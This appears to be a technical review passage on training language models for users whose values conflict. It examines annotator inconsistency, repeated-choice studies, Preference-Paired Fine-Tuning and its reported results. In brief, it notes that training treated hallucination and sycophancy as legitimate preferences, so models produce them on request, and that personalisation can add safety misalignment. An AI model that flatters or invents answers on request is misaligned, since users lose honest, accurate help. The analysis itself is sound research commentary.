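These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In 2024, reward models could already apply a stated criterion but had more trouble inferring one from a situation. Training on about 34,000 examples improved their performance a great deal. They could also fail to take the context into account at all. In one test, Pitis and colleagues told the models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct still preferred the ordinarily better response 86.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the trained Mistral model.

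Following a known criterion is one problem, and guessing an unrecorded one is another. Pitis and colleagues separate the two with an inequality. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one response really is than the other in the true context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be a model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

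The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if given the correct context. The second is the extra error from assuming the wrong one. Training on the reversal data reduces the first term, but someone still has to supply or guess the context. A context that states the answer, such as "the preferred response is 'stay'", makes the first term zero, but guessing that context is as hard as guessing her choice.

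One of their experiments comes close to this. They took 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 write a likely criterion for each. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two responses, the criterion raised the trained model's agreement with users from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. Most of that gain probably comes from GPT-4 having seen the user's choice. A plausible criterion can justify almost any choice, including a mistake, so an inferred criterion is weak evidence that the user was applying it.

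### Contradictions across conversations

A person's other conversations may supply the missing context, but an apparent contradiction between them isn't always a conflict in values. Suppose the woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she can't afford to miss a month's rent, and on Thursday asks it to make her sound eager in an email to the start-up. A program that looked for contradictions would flag the two conversations. Yet both messages would fit her preferences if she wanted caution when budgeting and ambition when writing to a possible employer.

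Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built CUPID, a benchmark for preferences of this kind, from 756 histories of conversations between users and chatbots, which people checked and edited. In each conversation, the user makes a request in a particular context and reveals a preference through feedback over several turns. The model then gets a new request and must infer which earlier preference applies. The researchers prepared the histories for this test, so the histories can't show how often real users' preferences change with context, but they do suggest what to look for in a real history. If the woman asks for caution again the next time she plans her budget, the change was probably tied to the context, but if she never does, she may have changed her mind.

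### Answers without a settled preference

These methods assume that a choice expresses some preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave hardly related answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes" because the respondents had no real opinion on the question.

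Ghafouri and colleagues looked for something similar in feedback on AI. They searched two datasets for cases in which one annotator had rated two very similar items. In PRISM, people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found this in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

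In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One annotator had rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four groups:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** the content gave the annotator nothing to have a preference about, as with the greeting.
- **Constructed preferences (14):** the annotator seems to have formed a view on the spot, using whichever consideration came to mind.
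- **Measurement artifacts (4):** the annotator probably misread the task. One gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1):** the annotator gave 63 and 85 to a response that agreed with a political opinion.

These shares are not estimates of how much preference data reflects no real preference. All 44 cases were selected because their ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also assigned the groups largely by content, so trivial exchanges were bound to be classed as non-attitudes.

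The second group may include within-person conflict. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator is thinking about. Someone who values both fairness and directness could give both ratings. The woman's choice between "stay" and "go" could vary for the same reason, and it would be wrong to discard her answers as noise.

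PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent. Of the 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. With only three pairs of prompts, the percentage depends heavily on whether the two wordings in each pair ask for the same thing.

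Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency does not average out like random error, because it goes along with more lenient ratings. But an annotator who rates almost everything above 90 will hardly ever have ratings that differ by 15 points, and so will look both consistent and strict, which could also explain the link. This change in verdicts shows that majority labels depend heavily on the choice of annotators, but not that the consistent ones are closer to the truth. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

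*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small test that comes closer to the woman's situation because people judged answers to their own questions. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). When they had first called one response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Some of the other 24 answers may have been "about the same" rather than reversals, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

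As a rough illustration, suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$. Two independent answers then match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a 68% match corresponds to $p = 0.8$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would multiply the model's odds of producing the favourite over the alternative by about a million, whether the other 20% of answers are slips or come from a second value.

### Moral choices over two weeks

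*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies on repeated choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

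Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise them. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided, two against two or four against four. They were also less consistent on comparisons close to the point where they would switch from one patient to the other, as estimated from their other choices.

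If a person's answers change more often on hard comparisons than on easy ones, conflict may be causing some of the instability, but noise could also explain the pattern. Pure carelessness should affect easy and hard comparisons about equally, but small lapses of attention are more likely to change an answer when the choice is close.

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measuring how well the models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people had fixed views and answered with constant noise, the time between sessions would not affect agreement, so the decline suggests some real change, though not much over two weeks.

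The researchers then divided people at the median on two measures: how steady their repeated answers were, and how steady their fitted models were.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Relied on fewer features over time, from a higher start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
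| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Kept using many features, and changed how much each one counted |

The last row is hard to interpret. Each fitted model rests on only 60 choices, so erratic answers would make its weights move even if the person's values stayed the same. The researchers measured the movement as a running total, which can only grow from one session to the next. They acknowledge that these people may have been revising their priorities or may have answered somewhat at random. The first row is also ambiguous, because people who come to rely on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them or may have become tired.

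Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using a method adapted from DPO. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors in every group. Anyone who answers erratically is hard to predict, so these gaps are weak evidence of the cause. The unsteady group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training, clearly in three of four tests. This is a better clue, but either a change in their views or growing carelessness would produce it.

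The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions about strangers. The woman would be deciding about her own life, with more at stake and more time to think. Her views could be steadier than theirs, or could change more as she learns about the start-up.

### Evidence that would separate conflict, change and noise

Repeated questions can separate a change of mind from noise if some of the repeats come close together and others far apart. Suppose the woman chooses "stay" with probability $p_1$ in the first week and $p_2$ in the third. Two answers from the same week differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which averages $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$ over the two weeks. Two answers from different weeks differ with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

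$$(p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

Disagreement within a week measures everything except a change in her preference, so any extra disagreement between weeks measures how far her preference has moved. If her chance of choosing one option falls from 90% to 40%, her answers differ 33% of the time within a week, on average, and 58% of the time between weeks. The difference, 0.25, is the square of the 0.5 change in that chance. The calculation assumes that she doesn't remember her earlier answer and repeat it. Keswani and colleagues asked their six questions twice per session, as this comparison requires.

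The same arithmetic works for contexts. In the earlier example, she chose "stay" 90% of the time when she was thinking about her family and 20% when she was thinking about her career. Two answers would differ 25% of the time on average if they came from the same context, and 74% of the time if they came from different contexts. Most of what looked like inconsistency would be a conflict between two values, each favoring a fairly clear answer. Switching from the family context to the career context and back would also rule out a lasting change of mind, because her first answer would return.

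Repeating the comparison is less informative if she is evenly torn, because she might choose "stay" half the time in every week, and so might someone who doesn't care. Under Flanigan and Si's definition, conflict requires strong evidence on both sides, which suggests a way to tell the two apart. We could ask her which response better protects her income and which does more for her career. If she is in conflict, she should give the same clear answers each time, even while her overall choice keeps changing. If she is indifferent or not paying attention, these answers should be weak or erratic too.

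Some indirect evidence supports relying on narrow questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings were highly stable. Different annotators agreed more about similarity of form (a correlation of 0.69) than about overall similarity (0.47), but no more about similarity of meaning (0.45). Judging similarity is easier than judging what one wants, so this shows only that people can answer some questions about chatbot responses consistently.

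The table sets out what each explanation would predict in its simplest form. Real cases can be mixtures.

| | Same question, same day | Same question, weeks later | One value named at a time | Separate scores for each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Answers often differ | No more different than on the same day | Choice reverses reliably | Strong, opposed and stable |
| Change of mind | Answers mostly agree | Answers differ and stay changed | Same verdict for each value as before | Stable, while their importance shifts |
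| Noise or no opinion | Answers often differ | No more different than on the same day | Answers remain erratic | Weak or erratic |

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues argue that this is necessary, because even several sessions of choices did not let them work out why individuals had changed their answers. But stated reasons also have limits. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators chose a reason for each preference from a short list, such as "more helpful" or "less harmful". The link between these reasons and whether annotators agreed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Reading behaviour was more informative, as annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often. This could be an easy-to-collect sign of a hard choice, but the study measured disagreement between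 people rather than within one person, and a reader may go back and forth because of conflict, confusion or difficulty.

A reason is more convincing if it predicts other choices. If the woman says she chose "stay" because of her rent, she should be more willing to choose "go" once the start-up offers to match her salary. If she still chooses "stay", rent was probably not the whole reason. Testing reasons this way guards against the problem in the Chatbot Arena experiment, where GPT-4 wrote its explanations after seeing the choices.

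Few public datasets allow any of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same response twice. They suggest that developers repeat a small subset of questions, which would cost much less than repeating them all. Developers could use the repeats to estimate roughly how noisy the whole dataset is, but not to classify each of the woman's comparisons, and the ones that matter most to her may never be repeated.

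## What happens when a model is trained on both sides of a conflict at once?

Repeated questions might confirm that the woman is in conflict, and that she chooses "stay" for security and "go" for achievement. With ordinary DPO, training on one choice would still work against the other. Wang and colleagues' method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), avoids this by using two-sided examples that name the value in the input, so that one model can learn both answers. In their experiments, PFT usually does much better than training on one side only. Its advantage over simpler ways of training on both sides is smaller and harder to explain, and whoever writes the prompt still has to choose between the sides.

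### The paired loss and its weights

The PFT loss is the weighted sum of two SFT losses given earlier, with $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set by hand. Here, "go" is the positive side.

The value descriptions do most of the work. Without them, both answers would compete for probability under the same prompt, and training would minimise

$$-\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(\text{go} \mid x) \;-\; \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(\text{stay} \mid x).$$

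If the model writes one of these two answers, the loss is lowest when the probability of "go" is $\lambda_+/(\lambda_+ + \lambda_-)$. With equal weights, the model would answer "go" half the time, and with weights of 1 and 0.5, it would do so two-thirds of the time. When the input includes the descriptions, the two loss terms involve separate probabilities, one for "go" given a bold person and one for "stay" given a cautious person. Both can approach one whatever the weights are, so the weights matter only if the model has too little capacity or training to fit both sides. Making $\lambda_-$ twice as large as $\lambda_+$ would not teach the model that the woman cares twice as much about security.

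PFT imitates demonstrations rather than learning from comparisons, so someone has to supply a good answer for each side and name the value behind it.

Comparisons can also train a model on both sides of a conflict if each one includes an instruction. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) had a stronger model write two responses to the same prompt, each following a different style instruction. He then made two comparisons, with the first response preferred under its own instruction and rejected under the other. Without the instructions, the two comparisons would cancel exactly, as in the 50% row of the earlier table. With the instructions in the prompt, the comparisons have different inputs and don't conflict, so DPO can learn both.

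Gallego trained five models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, on 900 such comparisons. An LLM judge then scored new responses from 0 to 100 and checked whether each score fell in the band the instruction specified. All five models improved. For Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, the share of responses in the right band rose from 60% to 83%. This is evidence that a model can learn to reverse a comparison on request, but the instructions concerned writing style, from conventional to absurd, where requests are easy to follow.

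### Training on both sides together or in turn

A program could update the model on both halves of a pair together, or on one half and then the other. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the two losses, which point in the direction of steepest increase, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A joint update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\lambda_+ g_+ + \lambda_- g_-).$$

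If the program takes the positive half first, it computes the negative half's gradient at weights that have already moved. Wang and colleagues expand the result of the two steps:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\lambda_+ g_+ + \lambda_- g_-) + \eta^2 \lambda_+ \lambda_- H_- g_+ + O(\eta^3).$$

Here $H_-$ is the Hessian of the negative half's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how that loss's gradient varies with the weights. Reversing the order of the updates would make the extra term $\eta^2 \lambda_+\lambda_- H_+ g_-$, so the two orders give slightly different models. PFT uses joint updates, which remove the extra term.

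A model with a single weight shows the size of the effect. Suppose the bold side wants the weight to be $+1$ and the cautious side wants it to be $-1$, with losses $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta + 1)^2$. Starting from 0, a joint update leaves the weight where it is. With a learning rate of 0.1, a bold step takes it to 0.1 and a cautious step then takes it to $-0.01$. If the program repeats the two steps in this order, the weight settles at about $-0.05$, a slight lean towards the side that always comes last. The lean is roughly half the learning rate, so it would be tiny at the rate of 0.00005 that Wang and colleagues used. (A real model has no single weight to fight over, and its curvature may be much greater.)

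The extra term isn't necessarily harmful. If the order is random, its average is

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2 \lambda_+\lambda_-\,(H_- g_+ + H_+ g_-) = \tfrac12\,\eta^2\lambda_+\lambda_-\,\nabla(g_+ \cdot g_-),$$

which moves the weights in the direction that makes the two gradients agree more. A step for one side then does less damage to the other, or even helps it. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives a term of this kind for successive batches from one task, and uses it to explain why a training method that takes steps in sequence generalises well.

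The order matters more when training finishes one side before starting the other. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on a second. They measured the share of held-out comparisons in which the model favoured the chosen response more strongly than it had before DPO, so 50% means no overall change.

| Order of training (dataset) | First objective after stage one | First objective after stage two |
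|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbosity, then coherence (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherence, then verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |

The model usually lost part of what it had learned first. On HH-RLHF it lost more helpfulness than harmlessness, while on PKU-SafeRLHF it kept all of its early safety training. Training on one objective alone could also damage the other. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness figure was 38.1%, well below the neutral 50%.

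Bhandari and colleagues thought opposing gradients might explain the forgetting, but found that the gradients were nearly at right angles. They suggest that the weights drift in ways that affect the first objective indirectly. Their objectives were also fairly easy to reconcile. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both halves, and no comparison had its winner reversed. The woman's two answers respond to the same question, so without value descriptions the gradients would probably oppose each other more directly.

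Joint training seems the safer default. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that running supervised fine-tuning and then preference training is suboptimal. Their joint method did better with similar compute. They studied two stages of training rather than two opposing values, but in both cases the model can forget the first while learning the second.

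### The argument for people between the two sides

Most people are neither purely bold nor purely cautious. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that training on the two extremes should also help with people in between. It has four steps:

1. Turn every value description into a vector $p$, and assume that one person's possible preferences form a smooth surface with only a few dimensions.
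2. Choose $M$ descriptions as anchors, so that every point on the surface lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. This distance is the covering radius.
3. Assume that, for the same scenario and answer, changing the description changes the loss by at most $L_p$ times the distance moved. The number $L_p$ is the model's sensitivity to the description.
4. Use a standard inequality to limit how far the average loss on $n$ examples per anchor can fall below the true average.

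With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected loss $R$ for every person on the surface then satisfies

$$R(\theta; p) \;\le\; \max_i \hat R(\theta; p_i) + L_p\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the examples. With two anchors, 1,000 examples for each and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is only 0.047. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the middle term, and Wang and colleagues argue that PFT reduces both of its factors.

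The claim about $\varepsilon$ is correct but has little to do with PFT. If the two descriptions are a distance $D$ apart, someone halfway between them is $D/2$ from the nearest anchor. With only one anchor, the person at the far end would be $D$ away. But the radius depends only on which descriptions are in the data, so it would be the same for SFT or DPO on the same two anchors. The claim can help explain why training on both sides works better than training on one, but not why PFT would work better than other two-sided methods.

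The claim about $L_p$ is unproven. Wang and colleagues argue that fitting opposite descriptions together smooths out changes in the loss, but a model that switches sides on request has to be sensitive to the description. If it writes "go" with a probability of 90% for a bold person and 10% for a cautious one, the loss on "go" is 0.11 and 2.30 respectively, so $L_p$ must be at least $2.20/D$. For someone halfway between, $L_p\,\varepsilon$ is then at least 1.10. This term grows as the model gets better at separating the two sides. Training could make the change between them more gradual, but it can't make the total change small without weakening the model's ability to switch sides, which PFT is meant to provide.

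The example also violates the assumption that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The loss is a negative log-probability, so it has no upper limit and exceeds 1 whenever the probability is below about 37%. Capping the loss at 1 would make the inequality hold, but $L_p\,\varepsilon$ would still be at least 0.45 in the example, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1.

Two further gaps are more technical. The inequality in step 4 applies to a model fixed before the examples are drawn, but training uses the examples to choose the model. The inequality would hold for fresh test examples, but showing that it holds for the training data would take more work. The proof also treats neighbouring descriptions as if they had the same answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this needs an extra assumption, and reply that both sides of a pair share the same scenarios. The two sides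 do share scenarios but have different right answers, which is why the pair is in the dataset.

Every test question names one of the two extremes, so the experiments don't test whether PFT gives good advice to someone who is, say, 60% cautious.

### The Value Conflict Dilemma data

Wang and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, called Value Conflict Dilemma (VCD). It has 4,652 items covering four pairs of opposed traits:

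| First side | Second side |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Risk-averse |
| Competitive | Collaborative |
| Immediate gratification | Delayed gratification |
| Intuitive | Analytical |

GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and between two and five options for each, and labelled every option with the side it served. Its instructions were to write specific, realistic decisions from everyday or professional life, make every option reasonable and appealing in some way, and avoid mentioning the traits in the question. The woman's job offer would fit easily under the first pair.

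Human annotators checked 200 of the scenarios. They agreed with 98.29% of the labels, and with one another 97.23% of the time. They also confirmed that nearly every option served only one side. However, they judged whether GPT-4o's labels were correct instead of assigning their own, which is easier and may have made agreement more likely. Requiring each option to serve only one side also excludes compromises. Working for the start-up at weekends might be good advice, for example, but it would be unsuitable as a VCD option because it is partly cautious and partly bold.

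VCD describes traits rather than people who hold both values of a pair and have to choose between them. Researchers can use it to test whether a model follows a named side, but it doesn't record which side a person with that conflict would want.

The model took three kinds of test. In the pick-one test, it received a value description and had to choose an option that served that value. In the select-all test, it had to list every option that did. A list with any wrong option scored zero, and a correct but incomplete list earned partial credit. In the open-ended test, the model saw the scenario without options and wrote its own answer. A GPT-4o model then rated, on a ten-point scale, how well the answer matched the requested side.

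### Accuracy on the two sides

Wang and colleagues trained adapters for three open models released in 2024, using about 1,000 examples each time. They compared PFT with SFT, DPO and controllable preference optimisation (CPO), an earlier method that adds explicit control settings to preference training. These are the pick-one results, in per cent, for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | First side | Second side | Average |
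|---|---|---|---|
| None, description in the prompt | 48.30 | 63.51 | 55.91 |
| SFT on the first side | 85.29 | 35.32 | 60.30 |
| SFT on the second side | 33.68 | 85.61 | 59.65 |
| SFT on both sides | 85.06 | 74.20 | 79.63 |
| DPO on both sides | 77.75 | 73.94 | 75.85 |
| CPO on both sides | 84.10 | 75.50 | 79.80 |
| PFT | 88.29 | 81.84 | 85.07 |

One-sided SFT taught the model to favour one kind of answer even when the prompt asked for the other. After training on the first side, it gave the second kind of answer only 35% of the time when asked, far less often than before. A model trained this way on data from bold customers would give the woman bold advice even if she had just described herself as cautious.

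Adding the other side's data fixed most of this. With ordinary SFT, the average rose from 60.30 to 79.63, and PFT added another 5 points.

The larger models show narrower margins over the best alternative, which was DPO on both sides.

| Model | No training | SFT, both sides | DPO, both sides | PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.00 | 59.82 | 73.32 | 74.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.88 | 86.62 | 87.01 | 88.88 |

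PFT scores 1.6 points higher than two-sided DPO on the first model and 1.9 points higher on the second. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, DPO scores higher on the second side, 74.40 to 72.38. Wang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs for these scores, so a different random seed could reverse the order of the two methods.

It is also unclear why PFT should beat two-sided SFT. On Qwen2.5-7B, PFT scored 15 points higher, and two-sided SFT did worse than no training. But if $\lambda_+ = \lambda_- = 1$, the PFT loss is twice the average SFT loss over the two halves of the data. Both methods used the same settings, with 16 examples in each update. If the SFT examples were also in random order, only about one update in 33,000 would contain a single side, and the two methods should produce almost the same model.

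PFT and the SFT baseline probably differed in some other way. The baseline may have trained on the two sides in turn instead of mixing them, PFT may have used two answers for every one that SFT used, or the answers themselves may have differed. Wang and colleagues describe training on written reasoning from ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and they got similar results whichever model wrote it. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from imitating one particular model, but a fair test would also need to give the SFT baseline the same reasoning. A useful experiment would train on identical texts and change only whether the two halves of each pair are presented together.

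Unlike the Qwen models, Llama-3.1-8B improved on both sides of VCD after one-sided training. After DPO on the first side alone, its accuracy on the second side rose from 55.48% to 84.79%, a larger gain than on the first side. The model may have learned mainly how to answer this kind of question, or how to use the description in the prompt. One-sided training can therefore damage the other side, but it doesn't always do so.

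### The headline figures

In their summary, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 96.67%, a top open-ended score of 8.69, and a 44.76% improvement in alignment with individual users, but their tables support much weaker claims.

The 96.67% comes from Llama-3.1-8B on the second dataset, the Behavioral Question Datasets (BQD). Two-sided SFT got exactly the same scores, 98.67% on one side and 94.67% on the other. The BQD scores for SFT, DPO and PFT all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 150, so both methods apparently made 2 errors on the first side and 8 on the second. We would expect this result if the two methods amount to the same training.

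BQD is also a poor test of value conflict. The seven behaviours in its source match those that *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used to test a way of steering models without training. That paper held out 50 questions for each behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept hallucination, myopic reward (caring only about the short term) and sycophancy, which would account for the 150 questions. The opposite descriptions ask for accuracy, long-term thinking and honesty. Choosing between the short and the long term can be a real dilemma, but few users value made-up answers. Half of the 96.67% therefore measures how reliably the model gives a bad answer when told to.

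The open-ended score of 8.69 is also for the side that asks for hallucination, short-sightedness and sycophancy. Two-sided DPO scored higher on the same test, at 8.93.

In open-ended answers on VCD, untrained models already scored between 8.27 and 8.59 for cautious, collaborative, patient and analytical traits, and PFT raised these scores by only 0.05 to 0.34 points. It raised scores for the opposite traits by 1.0 to 1.2 points, for example from 6.54 to 7.53 on Qwen2.5-3B. Without training, then, the woman could get a good case for staying but a weaker case for going, and PFT narrows this gap without closing it.

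Human judges accepted 83% of the model-assigned scores they checked. They noticed that the rating model sometimes scored fluent answers too high and neutral reasoning too low. Scoring neutral reasoning too low matters for conflicts, because good advice to someone who is torn may well weigh both sides.

The "44.76% improvement" is probably an accuracy score mistaken for an improvement. In the VCD results, Qwen2.5-3B's average select-all accuracy was 44.76 after PFT, compared with 11.64 before training and 28.02 after SFT on the second side, the best one-sided result. The improvement would be 33.1 points over no training, or 16.7 points over the best one-sided model.

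Some of the baselines' averages are also wrong, including one that makes PFT look better than it is. On the same select-all test, two-sided DPO scored 41.13 on one side and 39.62 on the other, which averages 40.38, but the table gives 35.17. Correcting this reduces PFT's lead from 9.6 points to 4.4. On the larger models, PFT's select-all lead over two-sided DPO was 2.1 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 5.5 points (Llama-3.1-8B). The select-all leads are more consistent than the pick-one margins and are the best evidence that PFT adds something to two-sided training.

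Other errors favour the baselines. On BQD with Qwen2.5-3B, the table gives an average of 69.18 for both versions of contrastive activation addition (CAA), the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues, but the two sides' scores average only about 59 in each version. The error makes CAA look almost equal to PFT, which averages 69.67. For one-sided CPO on VCD with Llama-3.1-8B, the printed average is 77.35, but the average calculated from the columns is 76.85.

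### Weights, data size and side effects

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different weights, first raising $\lambda_+$ from 0 to 1 with $\lambda_-$ fixed and then lowering $\lambda_-$. The model did badly on a side with zero weight, but even a small positive weight greatly improved its performance on that side. This fits the calculation above, in which any positive weight teaches a side if the description is in the input and training runs long enough. Select-all accuracy was highest when both weights were 1. A developer could use unequal weights to help with a side that is harder for the model to learn, but would need another method to represent how much a person cares about each value.

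Accuracy improved with more data up to about 1,000 examples and then levelled off. When Wang and colleagues removed about a third of the data, leaving about 650 examples, PFT did no better than one-sided training. They describe PFT as more data-efficient, but this result suggests the opposite. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to train on one person's record, since the woman might provide a few dozen examples, most without a named value.

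A model trained only on 1,000 examples about risk did best on questions about risk, but this training helped little with competition, patience or intuition. Training on all four pairs of traits gave more even results, though somewhat worse ones on each pair. With "1k" examples, the average was about the same as when training on a single pair, and with "4k" it was higher. A caption describes these numbers as examples per pair, but 4,000 for each of four pairs would be 16,000, more than three times the size of VCD. They are more likely to be totals, in which case the model learned all four pairs from roughly as many examples as were used for one.

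Even then, the traits must come from a list that someone drew up in advance. If the woman's real conflict were between ambition and loyalty to the colleagues she would leave behind, none of the four pairs would describe it well.

PFT had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the Qwen models' scores changed by no more than 0.3 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 68.0% to 66.7% after training on VCD. But MMLU would not detect a loss of safety. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that personalisation can introduce up to 20% safety misalignment. This is a particular concern for a model trained on sycophancy and hallucination as legitimate user preferences, because a suitable description in the prompt may be enough to produce them.

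### Steering by three past choices

After training, the model still needs information about which side a user is on. Wang and colleagues put three of the user's past choices into the prompt. The model infers a description of the user's preference from these choices and uses it to answer. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses information in the prompt without any change to its weights. If the woman had previously chosen a fixed-rate mortgage, an index fund and a refundable ticket, the model would infer that she is risk-averse and advise her to stay.

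Three choices are enough to identify a side if the person is fairly consistent. If she follows her usual side 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, the probability that at least two of her three choices point to that side is $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$, or about 90%. The method works best for people with the least conflict, since the probability is only 57% for someone who is almost evenly torn and follows her usual side 55% of the time.

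The choices also have to come from the same context as the new question. In an earlier example, the woman chose "stay" 90% of the time when she was thinking about her family and 20% when she was thinking about her career. If the model saw three choices from the family context, at least two would be "stay" 97% of the time. If she then asked about her career, the model would almost always give her the cautious answer, which she would want only 20% of the time. *Beyond Static Profiles* (2026) separates stable preferences, which hold in every context, from situational ones, and includes a dataset of 10,000 items for testing whether models can tell them apart. Three past choices seldom contain enough information to distinguish the two.

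Models also vary in how well they use such examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, on tasks that require a model to adapt to new information in the prompt. Many involved predicting one person's answers from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may leave models with strong expectations that a few examples can't override.

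PFT starts from instruction-tuned models, so it could inherit this weakness. However, two of the seven improvements were in predicting an individual's preferences between chatbot answers, which is close to what PFT needs. In a test with up to three earlier examples per person, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma 3 and lowered it from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen3-14B.

Models can be trained directly to infer what a person wants. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on sequences of answers from the same person or source, which trained them to update their predictions as they read. These models usually matched the pretrained ones on new tasks and sometimes did better. Singh, Hsu and colleagues train a model to infer a user's reward function from a few labelled comparisons. PFT's loss, by contrast, only trains a model to follow a description that someone has already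 written.

A plain instruction may work better than examples. In early experiments with Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, steered the model more effectively than examples in the prompt. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* reports that a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt improved models' agreement with that ranking by 14%. In the same paper's tests, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness, and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy, when they wrote free text than when they answered multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the cautious option in a VCD question may therefore not give equally cautious advice in a conversation.

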